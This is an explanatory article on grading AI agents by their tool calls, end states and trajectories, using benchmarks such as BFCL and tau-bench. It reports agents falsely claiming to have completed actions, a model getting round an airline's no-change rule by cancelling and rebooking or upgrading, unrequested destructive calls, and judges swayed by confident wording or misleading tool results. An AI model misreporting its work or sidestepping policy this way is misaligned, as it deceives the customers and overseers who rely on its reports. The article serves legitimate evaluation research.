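# Grading AI Agents Beyond the Final Answer: Trajectories, Tool Calls and Calibration

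## From grading one answer to grading an agent's run

In an evaluation, an AI system receives an input, and a program or a person scores its output. For years, evaluators usually asked language models questions and compared their short answers with an answer key. Developers now also build agents, which are language models that can run software tools, read the results and continue for dozens of steps. An agent may refund a purchase, repair a program or run an experiment. Its final message is a small part of that work and sometimes a false account of it, so evaluators need to check more than whether the message matches an answer key.

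### How answer grading works

The software that runs such a test, called the evaluation harness, sends the model a prompt and extracts the answer from its response. It then normalises the answer (removes differences that should not count, such as capitalisation) and compares it with a reference, the answer the test's makers treat as correct. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The model's accuracy is its average score over all items.

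*Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper on selecting documents for question answering, gives the middle steps in full. The prompt tells the model to finish with "Answer:" and its answer, and the program keeps whatever follows the last such marker. It lowercases that text, deletes punctuation, deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and squeezes repeated spaces into one. "The Eiffel Tower." and "eiffel tower" then become the same string. Write $n(\cdot)$ for this normalisation, $\hat{y}_i$ for the extracted answer to question $i$, and $G_i$ for the set of references for that question. Over $N$ questions,

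$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{g \in G_i}\mathbf{1}\left[n(\hat{y}_i) = n(g)\right]$$

Taking the maximum means that matching any one reference is enough. The convention comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a large reading-comprehension test, and *SAGE-QA* (2026) still uses it for its exact-match score. Mathematical answers need a different normalisation. The grading program in *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) takes the last boxed expression in the response, strips commas and units, and accepts any number or formula equivalent to the reference, so 3/2 passes when the reference is 1.5.

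Even people do poorly on exact match. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's answers to the same questions, and 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from words that one person included and another left out. For example, "monsoon trough" doesn't match "movement of the monsoon trough". A softer measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. In this example, both of the answer's words appear in the reference (precision 1), and they make up two of its four words once "the" is removed (recall 0.5), so F1 is about 0.67. The human score on F1 was 86.8%.

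Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured the damage on 141 answers from two language models, which human annotators had also judged. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which passes any response that contains the reference somewhere, cut the rejections to 19 but let 2 wrong answers through. So a match is good evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch says much less. (With only 26 wrong answers in the sample, the true rate of false acceptance under exact match could still be around 10%.)

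A strict answer key can also distort a headline result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. Among other faults, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the key had "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the rounding alone.

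### Four assumptions, and how an agent breaks them

Better references and more forgiving comparisons can fix all of these problems. Answer grading also rests on four assumptions that are harder to fix: the response is a single output containing everything worth scoring, the question has one correct answer or a short list of them, answering changes nothing in the world, and a model deserves no credit for expressing doubt.

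An agent produces many outputs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agents as systems that perceive an environment, invoke tools, keep state and act over long horizons. Each tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and its result feeds the next step. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), eight pairings of a model with agent software each attempted 100 research tasks, producing 800 runs with about 73,000 tool calls in total and an average of 92.3 steps per run. A mistake at step 5 can spoil everything after it, or the agent can notice and repair it at step 12. The final report may not show either, so the study analyses the complete run.

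An agent's task may also have no single correct answer. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a simulated customer-service test called τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic's engineers thought its solution was better for the customer. An airline might object to the loophole, but whoever wrote the reference answer had not anticipated it. Agents also produce outputs with no canonical wording, such as edited files or working code. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) count such unstructured outcomes among the main reasons agent tests are hard to grade.

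Unlike a model answering a quiz question, an agent can change outside records, for example by cancelling an order, and it can also falsely claim to have done so. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families for "false success", in which the agent claims to have completed an action that the database does not show. In one pattern, a retail agent tells the customer that the return request was submitted, but no return exists. False success accounted for 45–48% of failed runs in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani warns that one such domain is too few to show that the checking caused the difference.

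Grading doubt is already a problem for plain questions. Suppose a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right. Under 0-or-1 scoring, the guess scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini ranks first, with about −5 points per hundred questions against −56 for o4-mini. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know"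 and one gave partial credit. Some tests, such as *SAGE-QA*, accept an empty answer when the passage lacks the answer, but abstaining on any other question still scores zero.

Agents face uncertainty in the middle of a task, often just before an action they cannot undo. The right move may be to ask the customer, refuse, or hand over to a person. Tests of agents include such cases, but they can reward an agent for doing nothing. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, contains requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that a dummy agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On those tasks, doing nothing scores the same as refusing after looking up the ticket and reading the rules.

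### The parts of an agent evaluation

Most of the terms here follow Anthropic's usage. A task is one test item, which consists of instructions, a starting environment and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task by an agent. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a harness usually runs several trials per task. The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the ordered record of a trial, including its messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The end state is the condition of the environment when the trial stops, regardless of what the agent says about it. If a booking agent says it has reserved a flight, the end state is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

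A grader turns some part of a trial into a score, and one task can have several graders. The evaluation harness sets up the tasks, runs the trials, records the trajectories, applies the graders and adds up the scores. It differs from the agent harness, or scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent by passing on its tool calls and returning the results. A score always measures the model and scaffold together, as the CORE-Bench episode suggests.

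Graders come in three kinds. Code graders are programs that compare strings, run unit tests, query a database or look for particular tool calls. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they fail on valid variations that nobody anticipated. Model graders, or LLM judges, are language models that score a trial according to written instructions. They can grade free-form text, but they cost more, can give different scores to the same input, and need checking against people. Their scores can also depend on tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges that Advani tested rated runs with confident claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of what had happened. Human graders are the usual standard for the other two kinds, but they are slow and expensive. They can also make mistakes. Two annotators who separately looked up the facts for Feng and colleagues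 disagreed on 44 of 400 answers.

In practice, evaluators combine several kinds of grader. Anthropic outlines a test for a refund agent in which a judge scores empathy and clarity, and one program confirms that the refund exists. A second program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and made a refund call of at most $100. The agent is limited to ten turns. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, or weight the scores and set a threshold.

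### Four runs of one shop task

A smaller, invented task of the same kind is enough to compare graders. A customer writes to an online shop and asks to return item 1151 of order W2378, with the refund going to the original card. Shop policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before opening or changing an order. The agent has four tools: `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `get_policy` and `return_item`. The last records the return and triggers the refund. The reference path calls the tools in that order.

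| Run | Tool calls, in order | Return on record at the end | Identity check before opening the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `get_policy`, `return_item` | Yes | Yes |
| B | `get_policy`, `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `get_order`, `return_item` | Yes | Yes |
| C | `get_order`, `return_item` | Yes | No |
| D | `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `get_policy` | No | Yes |

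Run A follows the reference. Run B reads the policy first and fetches the same order twice; the second fetch is unnecessary but harmless. Run C opens the order and books the correct return without ever identifying the customer. Run D does all the preparation correctly but stops before calling `return_item`. Every `return_item` call in these runs has the correct item, order and card.

All four runs can end with the same message: "I have booked the return of item 1151, and the refund will go to your original card." If the reference answer is that same sentence, answer grading gives every run a score of 1, for an accuracy of 100%. Checking the shop's records would lower this to 75%, and enforcing the identity rule as well would lower it to 50%. Replacing the string comparison with an LLM judge or an experienced shop manager would not help if they saw only the closing message, because the four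 inputs are identical and any difference between their scores would be noise. Answer grading also creates the wrong incentive, because run D scores 1 for its false message but would have scored 0 for an honest "I have not been able to book the return".

To separate the four runs, and the less tidy ones that real agents produce, an evaluator has to ask further questions:

- Did each tool call name the right function and carry the right arguments?
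- Does the return exist when the trial stops, and would it exist after every one of, say, eight trials?
- How far does the order of calls depart from the reference path, and does the departure matter? In run B it hardly does.
- If nobody has written a reference path, was each step reasonable given what the agent knew at that point?
- Did the agent get the right result by breaking a rule, as in run C?
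- When an agent says it is 90% sure that a return went through, did it go through about nine times in ten?
- If the customer asks for an exception on which experienced staff would disagree, what counts as a good decision, and what can stand in for the answer key when there is none?
- How often does each grader pass a bad trial or fail a good one, and how far does that shift the reported score?

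## Checking a single tool call

A single tool call is the smallest part of a trajectory that a program can grade separately. In the shop task, the most important call is `return_item(order_id="W2378", item_ids=["1151"], refund_to="original_card")`. An agent can skip this call when the customer needs it, or make the call when it should have asked a question first. It can choose the wrong function, leave out an argument, make one up, send text where the function takes a list, or send the refund to the wrong place. If the customer wants to return items from two orders, the agent has to make two calls.

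*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool call into three successive decisions: whether the request needs a tool at all, whether the available tool can do what the user wants, and whether the request contains enough information for a valid call. A mistake in an early decision spoils the later ones, so even perfect arguments don't help if the agent shouldn't have called the function.

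### How BFCL compares calls

The best-known check comes from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Each item gives the model a request and the schemas of one or more functions. A schema lists a function's parameters, their types and which are required. In the single-turn part, "simple" items offer one function, "multiple" items offer several of which one fits, and "parallel" items need several calls at once. BFCL also has multi-turn tasks, where the grader checks the state of a simulated environment. Version 4 has 2,501 single-turn items with reference calls, going by the counts in *BFCL-v4*, the documentation from EvalScope, a library that runs the test.

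To compare a call with its reference, BFCL turns both into abstract syntax trees (ASTs). An AST is the structure that a parser extracts from program text. For a call, it has the function name at the top and a branch for each argument, while spacing and punctuation disappear. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models to call functions, summarises the matching rules, and *UniACE* (2026) restates the ones for parallel calls as instructions to an LLM judge. The procedure is roughly this:

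1. Parse the model's output into function calls. Output that does not parse fails.
2. Compare the function name with the name in the reference.
3. Check that no required parameter is missing and that the call contains no parameter unknown to the function.
4. Check the type of each value against the schema.
5. Look up each value in the reference's set of accepted values. Lists must agree element by element, in order.
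6. If the request needs several calls, pair each one with a different reference call.

Let $f$ be the function name in the call and $a$ its arguments, with $K(a)$ the set of parameter names that appear. The reference has function name $f^*$, required parameters $R$, and a set $V_p$ of accepted values for each parameter $p$. The schema gives all permitted parameters $S$ and their types $T_p$. Then

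$$\text{match} = \mathbf{1}[f=f^*]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R \subseteq K(a) \subseteq S]\cdot\prod_{p \in K(a)}\mathbf{1}[\text{type}(a_p)=T_p]\cdot\mathbf{1}[a_p \in V_p]$$

A parallel item passes only if the model makes the same number of calls as the reference and each call matches a different reference call. An agent with two orders to return can therefore make its two `return_item` calls in either order, but it gets no credit if only one is correct.

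Suppose the shop's schema makes `refund_to` optional, with `original_card` as the default, but the reference requires all three parameters and accepts only one value for each. Four variants of the call would then get these results.

| Change to the call | AST matching | Running the call in a test copy of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `refund_to` comes first | Pass, because the checker looks arguments up by name | Correct return and refund |
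| `item_ids="1151"` instead of a list | Fail at step 4 | An error, or a correct return if the function tolerates a string |
| `refund_to="store_credit"` | Fail at step 5 | No error, but the refund goes to the wrong place |
| No `refund_to` | Fail at step 3 | Correct return and refund, through the default |

The last row is a false fail. The test writer can prevent it by specifying in the reference that the argument may be omitted, or the checker can read the default from the schema.

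The `return_item` calls in runs A, B and C of the shop task pass this check, and run D fails because it has no such call. Run C passes because its fault, the missing identity check, is not part of the call.

Running a call shows whether the function accepts it and what comes back, so an equivalent call can pass even if it isn't listed as a correct answer. One BFCL item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that shows a six 60% of the time. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. An agent could instead count the rolls that are not sixes and use `k=15, p=0.4`. Both calls return about 0.0013, so a check of the result, with some allowance for rounding, accepts the second call, while AST matching rejects it.

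A call that runs without an error can still be wrong, as the store-credit variant shows. Xu and colleagues' process for building test items includes a step that checks the content of returned results. When they removed that step, the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 78%. To run calls, evaluators also need a working function that is safe to use, and they often don't have one for payments or private services.

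### Correct calls that the matcher rejects

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, needed to grade calls on a large scale to train a program that picks the cheapest adequate model for each request. They graded the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with BFCL's checker and their own. On BFCL's single-turn items, the model scored 84.1% with BFCL's checker and 86.7% with theirs. The difference was much larger on Glaive, a set of nearly 84,000 items, where the scores were 44.0% and 88.5%, and on CONFETTI, 506 turns from human-written conversations, where they were 0% and 53.2%.

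BFCL's checker rejected some calls that were plainly fine. It rejected a book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" because the reference listed the keywords in the opposite order. It also failed calls that omitted a documented default, treated "15 June" and "15th June" as different dates, and aborted on any parameter whose schema type was "object". CONFETTI and Glaive were not written for this checker, so these failures are mostly a reason to avoid reusing it on other data and are only weak evidence about BFCL's own scores.

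Looser matching can cause errors too, by passing wrong calls. Agarwal and colleagues ignore the order of simple lists, so their check would also accept delivery stops in the wrong sequence. For longer strings, they accept a paraphrase if a small language model rates it as similar enough. They found their rules by studying rejected calls, which is a better way to find false fails than false passes.

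### When the right action is no call

BFCL also tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when it should. In one "irrelevance" item, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available function calculates body mass index. The model passes if it makes no call. By EvalScope's counts, version 4 has 1,124 such items.

As in τ-bench, models can score well on these irrelevance items by doing nothing, a weakness noted in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). In a port of the scorer to the software toolkit Llama Stack, with code mirrored on git.kvant.cloud, output that the parser cannot read also counts as making no call. Under that rule, a model that produced only gibberish would fail all 2,501 items with reference calls and pass all 1,124 irrelevance items. A stricter grader would also check whether the reply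 answered from the model's own knowledge or explained what was missing.

A test suite needs both queries that require the tool and queries that don't, because otherwise an agent could pass by always calling the tool or never calling it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes a test that checks whether an agent uses web search when a user asks for live weather. An agent that searches before every reply would pass. When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude.ai, its team wrote queries that need a search, such as one about the weather, and queries that the model should answer from existing knowledge, such as "who founded Apple?". Finding the right balance between searching too often and too rarely took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

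The most useful negative items look like positive ones. For the shop, a good one would have a customer ask whether item 1151 *can* be returned. The agent should look up the policy and answer, but not book the return.

### Counting whole requests and sorting the errors

PluginEval is built around this kind of near miss. It contains 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 2,500 need a call and 500 are negatives that resemble requests the tool could handle. Xu and colleagues count at the level of the request. A positive request is a true positive (TP) only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments, and otherwise it is a false negative (FN). A negative request is a false positive (FP) if the model calls the tool it should have left alone, or any tool at all where none fits, and otherwise a true negative (TN). Then

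$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+TN+FP}$$

An agent that never called anything would have a recall of zero and an accuracy of 16.7%.

Each failed request goes into one class. The main ones are a missed call ("miss recall"), a wrong argument ("parameter error") and a needless call on a negative request ("over recall"). These are the results from August 2026, in percent:

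| Model | Recall | Missed call | Wrong argument | Needless call (share of negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 33.2 |

The classes help in deciding what to fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same accuracy (68.2% and 67.8%), but Claude misses fewer calls and makes many more unnecessary ones. Dates and times are the largest source of wrong arguments for all five models.

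GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate in the argument column, partly because a request with a missed call is never counted as an argument error. Among requests where the model called all the required tools, GPT-5.4 got an argument wrong in about 26%, compared with 21% for Claude and Gemini. BFCL would fail a surplus call made alongside the correct ones on a positive request, but PluginEval's definitions don't cover it.

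PluginEval uses an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, to check whether a tool call's arguments mean the same thing as those in the reference. Three human reviewers checked 300 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% to 97% of them. They confirmed every missed or needless call the judge flagged, but only 88% to 93% of the argument errors.

### What moves a score when the model stays the same

Recall depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard items. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy items from 40% to 60%, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 49.2% to 70.4%.

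The format of the call can matter even more. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models twice on the same 309 items from BFCL v4. The models made ordinary JSON tool calls in one test and wrote a short Python script that called the functions in the other. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, but the other three scored 20 to 27 points lower. Those three tended to write the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so longer scripts crashed and scored zero.

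The choice of format can therefore reverse a ranking. In those results, from August 2026, GPT-4o beat GPT-5.6-Sol by 81.9% to 72.2% with JSON and lost by 55.0% to 82.8% with scripts, with margins of error of about 4 to 6 points on each figure. Format also affected how many parallel calls a model could manage. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when a request needed more than about 70 of them, while with scripts it made all 100. (Patel and colleagues describe BFCL's string comparison as ignoring punctuation as well as case. Agarwal and colleagues say it ignores only case.)

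Older leaderboard figures contain similar oddities. *Reasoning through Exploration* reproduces BFCL results dated August 26, 2025, in which GPT-5 scored 72.9% on the single-turn items that the benchmark's makers curated, nine points below the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B. OpenAI's o3 scored 88.5% on the "multiple" items in that group and 0% on every kind of parallel item. These scores are unlikely to reflect skill alone; o3's zeros look more like the result of an interface that returned one call at a time. Partial runs also distort the totals, because summary scores count any category that the user did not run as zero, according to *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Gorilla's page for the official software.

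References can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5 review all 506 CONFETTI entries, and a person accepted, rejected or edited each change it proposed. They corrected 71 references (14%). In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference call used the checking account's number. In another, the reference booked a 4:20 PM Eastern appointment for 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20. They also edited the conversation in 86 entries, nearly always because the reference assumed a year that the user had never mentioned. Altogether they changed 138 entries (27%).

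The true number of bad references in CONFETTI may be higher, since nobody checked the entries that GPT-5 marked correct. A 2026 audit of tool-calling benchmarks also found disagreements between graders and people.

### Judges with and without a reference

When an agent is serving real customers, there is no reference call to match, so developers also use LLM judges to check arguments before a call runs. Agarwal and colleagues tried a judge for their own labels but dropped it because it often accepted calls with subtly wrong values.

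In *Judges Follow the Reference* (October 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues investigated what such judges rely on. They tested five open-weight language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and two scoring models that return only a probability. Each judge was given one argument at a time, along with the last few steps of the conversation and the first 1,000 characters of each tool result. Developers often shorten a judge's input this way to save space.

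The researchers sorted correct values into five groups by source: values in the conversation as the judge saw it, values only in the part that had been cut, defaults from the schema, reformatted values, and values with no identifiable source. In the shop, a customer might ask to return "the blue kettle" when the number 1151 appears only near the end of a long `get_order` result. A judge with shortened input would see that number for the first time in the call it had to check.

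For each judge and benchmark, Ma and colleagues set a threshold $\tau$ at which the judge accepted 80% of all correct arguments. With $A_\tau(p)$ as the share of correct arguments from origin $p$ that it accepted, they defined the "derivation gap" as

$$\text{Gap}_\tau(p)=A_\tau(\text{visible})-A_\tau(p)$$

On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the gap for values in the cut text was 56 to 81 points. Missing information can explain much of that. But correct defaults also had gaps of 14 to 51 points on FC-RewardBench, a set of single-turn requests. Missing information can't explain those gaps, because nothing was cut and the judges could read each default in the schema. Defaults were not wrong more often in general, since 77% of them were correct, compared with 75% of the visible values.

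The pattern was clearer in a controlled test with four of the judges, where the researchers moved a value out of the user's request and into a list returned by an earlier call, next to seven wrong alternatives. They measured AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct value higher than a random wrong one, so 50% is guessing. AUROC was between 92% and 99.9% when the judges could see the correct entry, but fell to between 40% and 49% when that entry was cut off and a wrong one was still visible.

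The proposed remedy, DEREF, adds a second model that reads the full history but not the agent's proposed value. This model writes down the value it expects for each argument and where that value comes from, and the judge receives this as a reference. In the test with the cut-off entry, AUROC rose to between 98.4% and 99.6%. DEREF improved results in all 12 combinations of four judges and three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. Showing the judge more text helped less. On ComplexFuncBench, the largest judge scored 78.9% with shortened input, 85.5% with the full history and 95.1% with the shortened input plus a derived reference.

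The judges also followed bad references. Ma and colleagues changed only the correct value in the reference, replacing it with a wrong one. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real model errors, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. An error by the second model, or a tool result written to mislead it, could therefore get a bad call approved. The study did not test the most capable general-purpose models as judges, and they may be harder to mislead. Ma and colleagues still recommend that high-stakes calls be reviewed by a person or by a check that does not depend on the judge.

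## Checking the state an agent leaves behind, over repeated trials

A tool call matters mostly for what it changes. The customer in the shop task needs a return on record, and a program can look for that record directly, whichever calls the agent made to create it. State grading does this in four steps:

1. Load a fixed starting state. In the shop, order W2378 has arrived and has no return against it.
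2. Run the trial in its own copy of the environment, so that nothing else can alter the data.
3. Save a snapshot of the state when the trial stops. Some methods also need one from before it began.
4. Compare the snapshot with a reference. Test makers often produce the reference by running the correct calls on a second fresh copy.

Runs A, B and C pass because each leaves the correct return in the database, and run D fails. The database state does not show run B's extra read or run C's missing identity check.

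### Three ways to compare states

The strictest comparison is a full match, which requires the final database to be identical to the reference. This catches any stray change, but it also fails trials over harmless differences, such as an extra note on the order. A full match therefore suits only tasks with one acceptable outcome.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, instead compare the state before the trial with the state after it. Their 224 tasks run on copies of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). Let $T$ be the rows of all the tables, and let $\text{pk}$ be the primary key, the field that identifies a row. The difference has three parts:

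$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}}\setminus T_{\text{before}},\quad \Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}}\setminus T_{\text{after}},\quad \Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(e,e') : \text{pk}(e)=\text{pk}(e'),\ e\neq e'\}$$

A changed row belongs only in $\Delta_{\text{mod}}$, so the added and deleted parts have to match rows by key. The test maker then writes assertions about the difference. Each one specifies a kind of change, a table, conditions on some fields and an expected number of rows. For the shop, an assertion could require exactly one new row in the table of returns, with order W2378, item 1151 and the original card. Other assertions can forbid changes elsewhere. In one Agent-Diff task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other if it mentions Argentina. The difference shows whether the agent deleted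 the right copy.

The loosest method checks predicates, which are conditions on a few chosen fields of the final state. In Anthropic's refund test, for example, the ticket must have the status "resolved" and the refund the status "processed". The agent can change anything else in the state without failing the check.

All three methods agree on runs A to D. They disagree when the agent does something extra. Suppose the shop agent had more tools, and in each of these runs it also booked the correct return:

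| What else the agent did | Full match | Difference, with all other changes forbidden except notes | Predicates on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the customer's delivery address | Fail | Fail | Pass (false pass) |
| Added a harmless note to the order | Fail (false fail) | Pass | Pass |
| Cancelled another order, then restored it exactly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Told the customer the wrong refund date | Pass | Pass | Pass |

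No comparison of states can catch the mistakes in the last two rows. The difference-based method handles the note correctly only because the test maker anticipated notes. It would wrongly fail a run that made a harmless change the test maker hadn't anticipated.

### τ-bench and its successors

State grading became common for customer-service agents after Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) released *τ-bench*, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They worked at Sierra, which builds such agents. In each task the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The trial ends when the simulated customer sends a stop marker.

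The score is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database exactly matches the reference, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information as exact strings. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The customer may only be able to do the return or the exchange, and wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and its messages include the figures "54.04" and "41.64".

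A full match works here only if the customer's instructions lead to a single outcome. If they don't specify a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer may choose a different card each time. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never passed. They also acknowledge that a pass may not show success, because an agent can book a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. When the agent should refuse a request, the reference database is often the same as the starting one, which is why the dummy agent passed so many airline tasks with empty responses.

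(Pysklo and colleagues criticise τ-bench for checking only the target state, so that unrelated changes would go unnoticed. This doesn't fit Yao and colleagues' description, in which the whole database has to match.)

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain where the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide the customer through part of the repair. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could act alone. The airline and retail tasks kept both parts of the original score, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added voice conversations and a banking domain, where the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the right procedure. For most banking tasks, the grader in the UK AI Security Institute's version (published as UK Government BEIS) replays the required actions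 to produce the expected database.

These are some of the scores from 2024 to 2026, in percent:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61 | 35 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 88.9 | 70.1 | 98.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning (March 2026) | – | – | – | 25 |
| Kolibri-1 (October 2026) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 38.1 |

The last row comes from LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, which reproduces figures from the model's developer, Aleph Alpha. The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Anthropic added instructions to Claude's prompt to address known weaknesses, and also changed the telecom customer's prompt. Still, telecom scores have little room left to improve, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* marks all of τ²-bench as saturated. Banking is much harder. Even when Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the success rate reached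 only 40%.

### Wrong references and a disputed flight change

Agents lost some of the points in these scores because of errors in the benchmark. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, identifies reference actions that broke τ-bench's own policies. One airline reference sends a delayed passenger a $150 certificate, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation and the passenger wants neither. An agent that correctly sends nothing therefore fails. A retail reference exchanges an item for itself, which the policy forbids. The team corrected both domains and released the result as τ-Bench Verified.

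Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public leaderboard page for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A perfect agent would score 52% if those faults caused it to be marked wrong on all 24. The leaderboard now ranks agents separately on the other 26 tasks. τ³-bench includes more than 75 task fixes based on the Amazon analysis, according to *tau2 bench*, a copy of the project's documentation. A later audit of τ²-bench still found errors.

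Cuadron and colleagues also studied which steps decide the outcome. They compared the numbers of writes (calls that change something) and reads in each run with those in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in writes cut the odds of success by 96%, and each additional mismatch in reads cut them by 19%. Writes made up only 14% to 18% of steps. Part of this follows from how τ-bench grades, because an extra write usually leaves the database in the wrong state, while an extra read can't change it.

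The flight task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" with a better solution is harder to classify as an error. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy bookings, and the reference solution was to refuse. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model, Opus 4.5 found two ways round the rule. It either cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, or upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flight. Both left a database that didn't match the reference.

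The system card describes the behaviour more cautiously than the engineers did, as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. The model stopped behaving this way when Anthropic stated in the policy that no route to a change was acceptable. The original rules were ambiguous. In the example that opens the τ-bench paper, cancelling and rebooking is the intended solution, because that passenger had booked less than 24 hours earlier and could still cancel.

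Anthropic also scored its models on a corrected set of airline tasks. Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 77.4%, which left a gap of about ten points between two models that had scored almost the same on the original tasks. The corrections also fixed other faults, so the loopholes account for only part of the change. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

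### Unnecessary, repeated and unconfirmed calls

BFCL also grades its multi-turn tasks by state. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the method, based on the code. The tasks fall into four categories of 200 conversations each, set in eight simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. After each user turn, the grader runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if both copies have the same public state and every result returned by the reference calls also appears among the model's results so far, in any order.

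The check on results is meant for turns that only read data. Without it, a model that was supposed to look up a stock price could make an irrelevant call and still match the expected state. The check can also cause false failures, for instance when a model gets the same information from a different function that returns it in another form.

A model can make extra calls, such as deleting a file and recreating it, without penalty as long as the final state and the results match. The comparison also leaves out private attributes such as the file system's current folder, so it misses a move to the wrong folder unless a later call exposes it. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so a model that stops to ask "Shall I delete it?" gets no answer and fails the turn. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns delete files, send messages, spend money or do something similar without asking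 first.

Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a program that replays logged BFCL runs and counts such calls. They first ran each of the 128 functions in BFCL's simulators and compared the state before and after, finding that 79 only read the state and 49 change it. Two people and two language models then marked which of the 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. At least one of the four marked 24 functions, and all 24 count as destructive.

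The program counts these calls, among others:

- **Unrequested destructive calls**, beyond those that the reference makes in the same turn.
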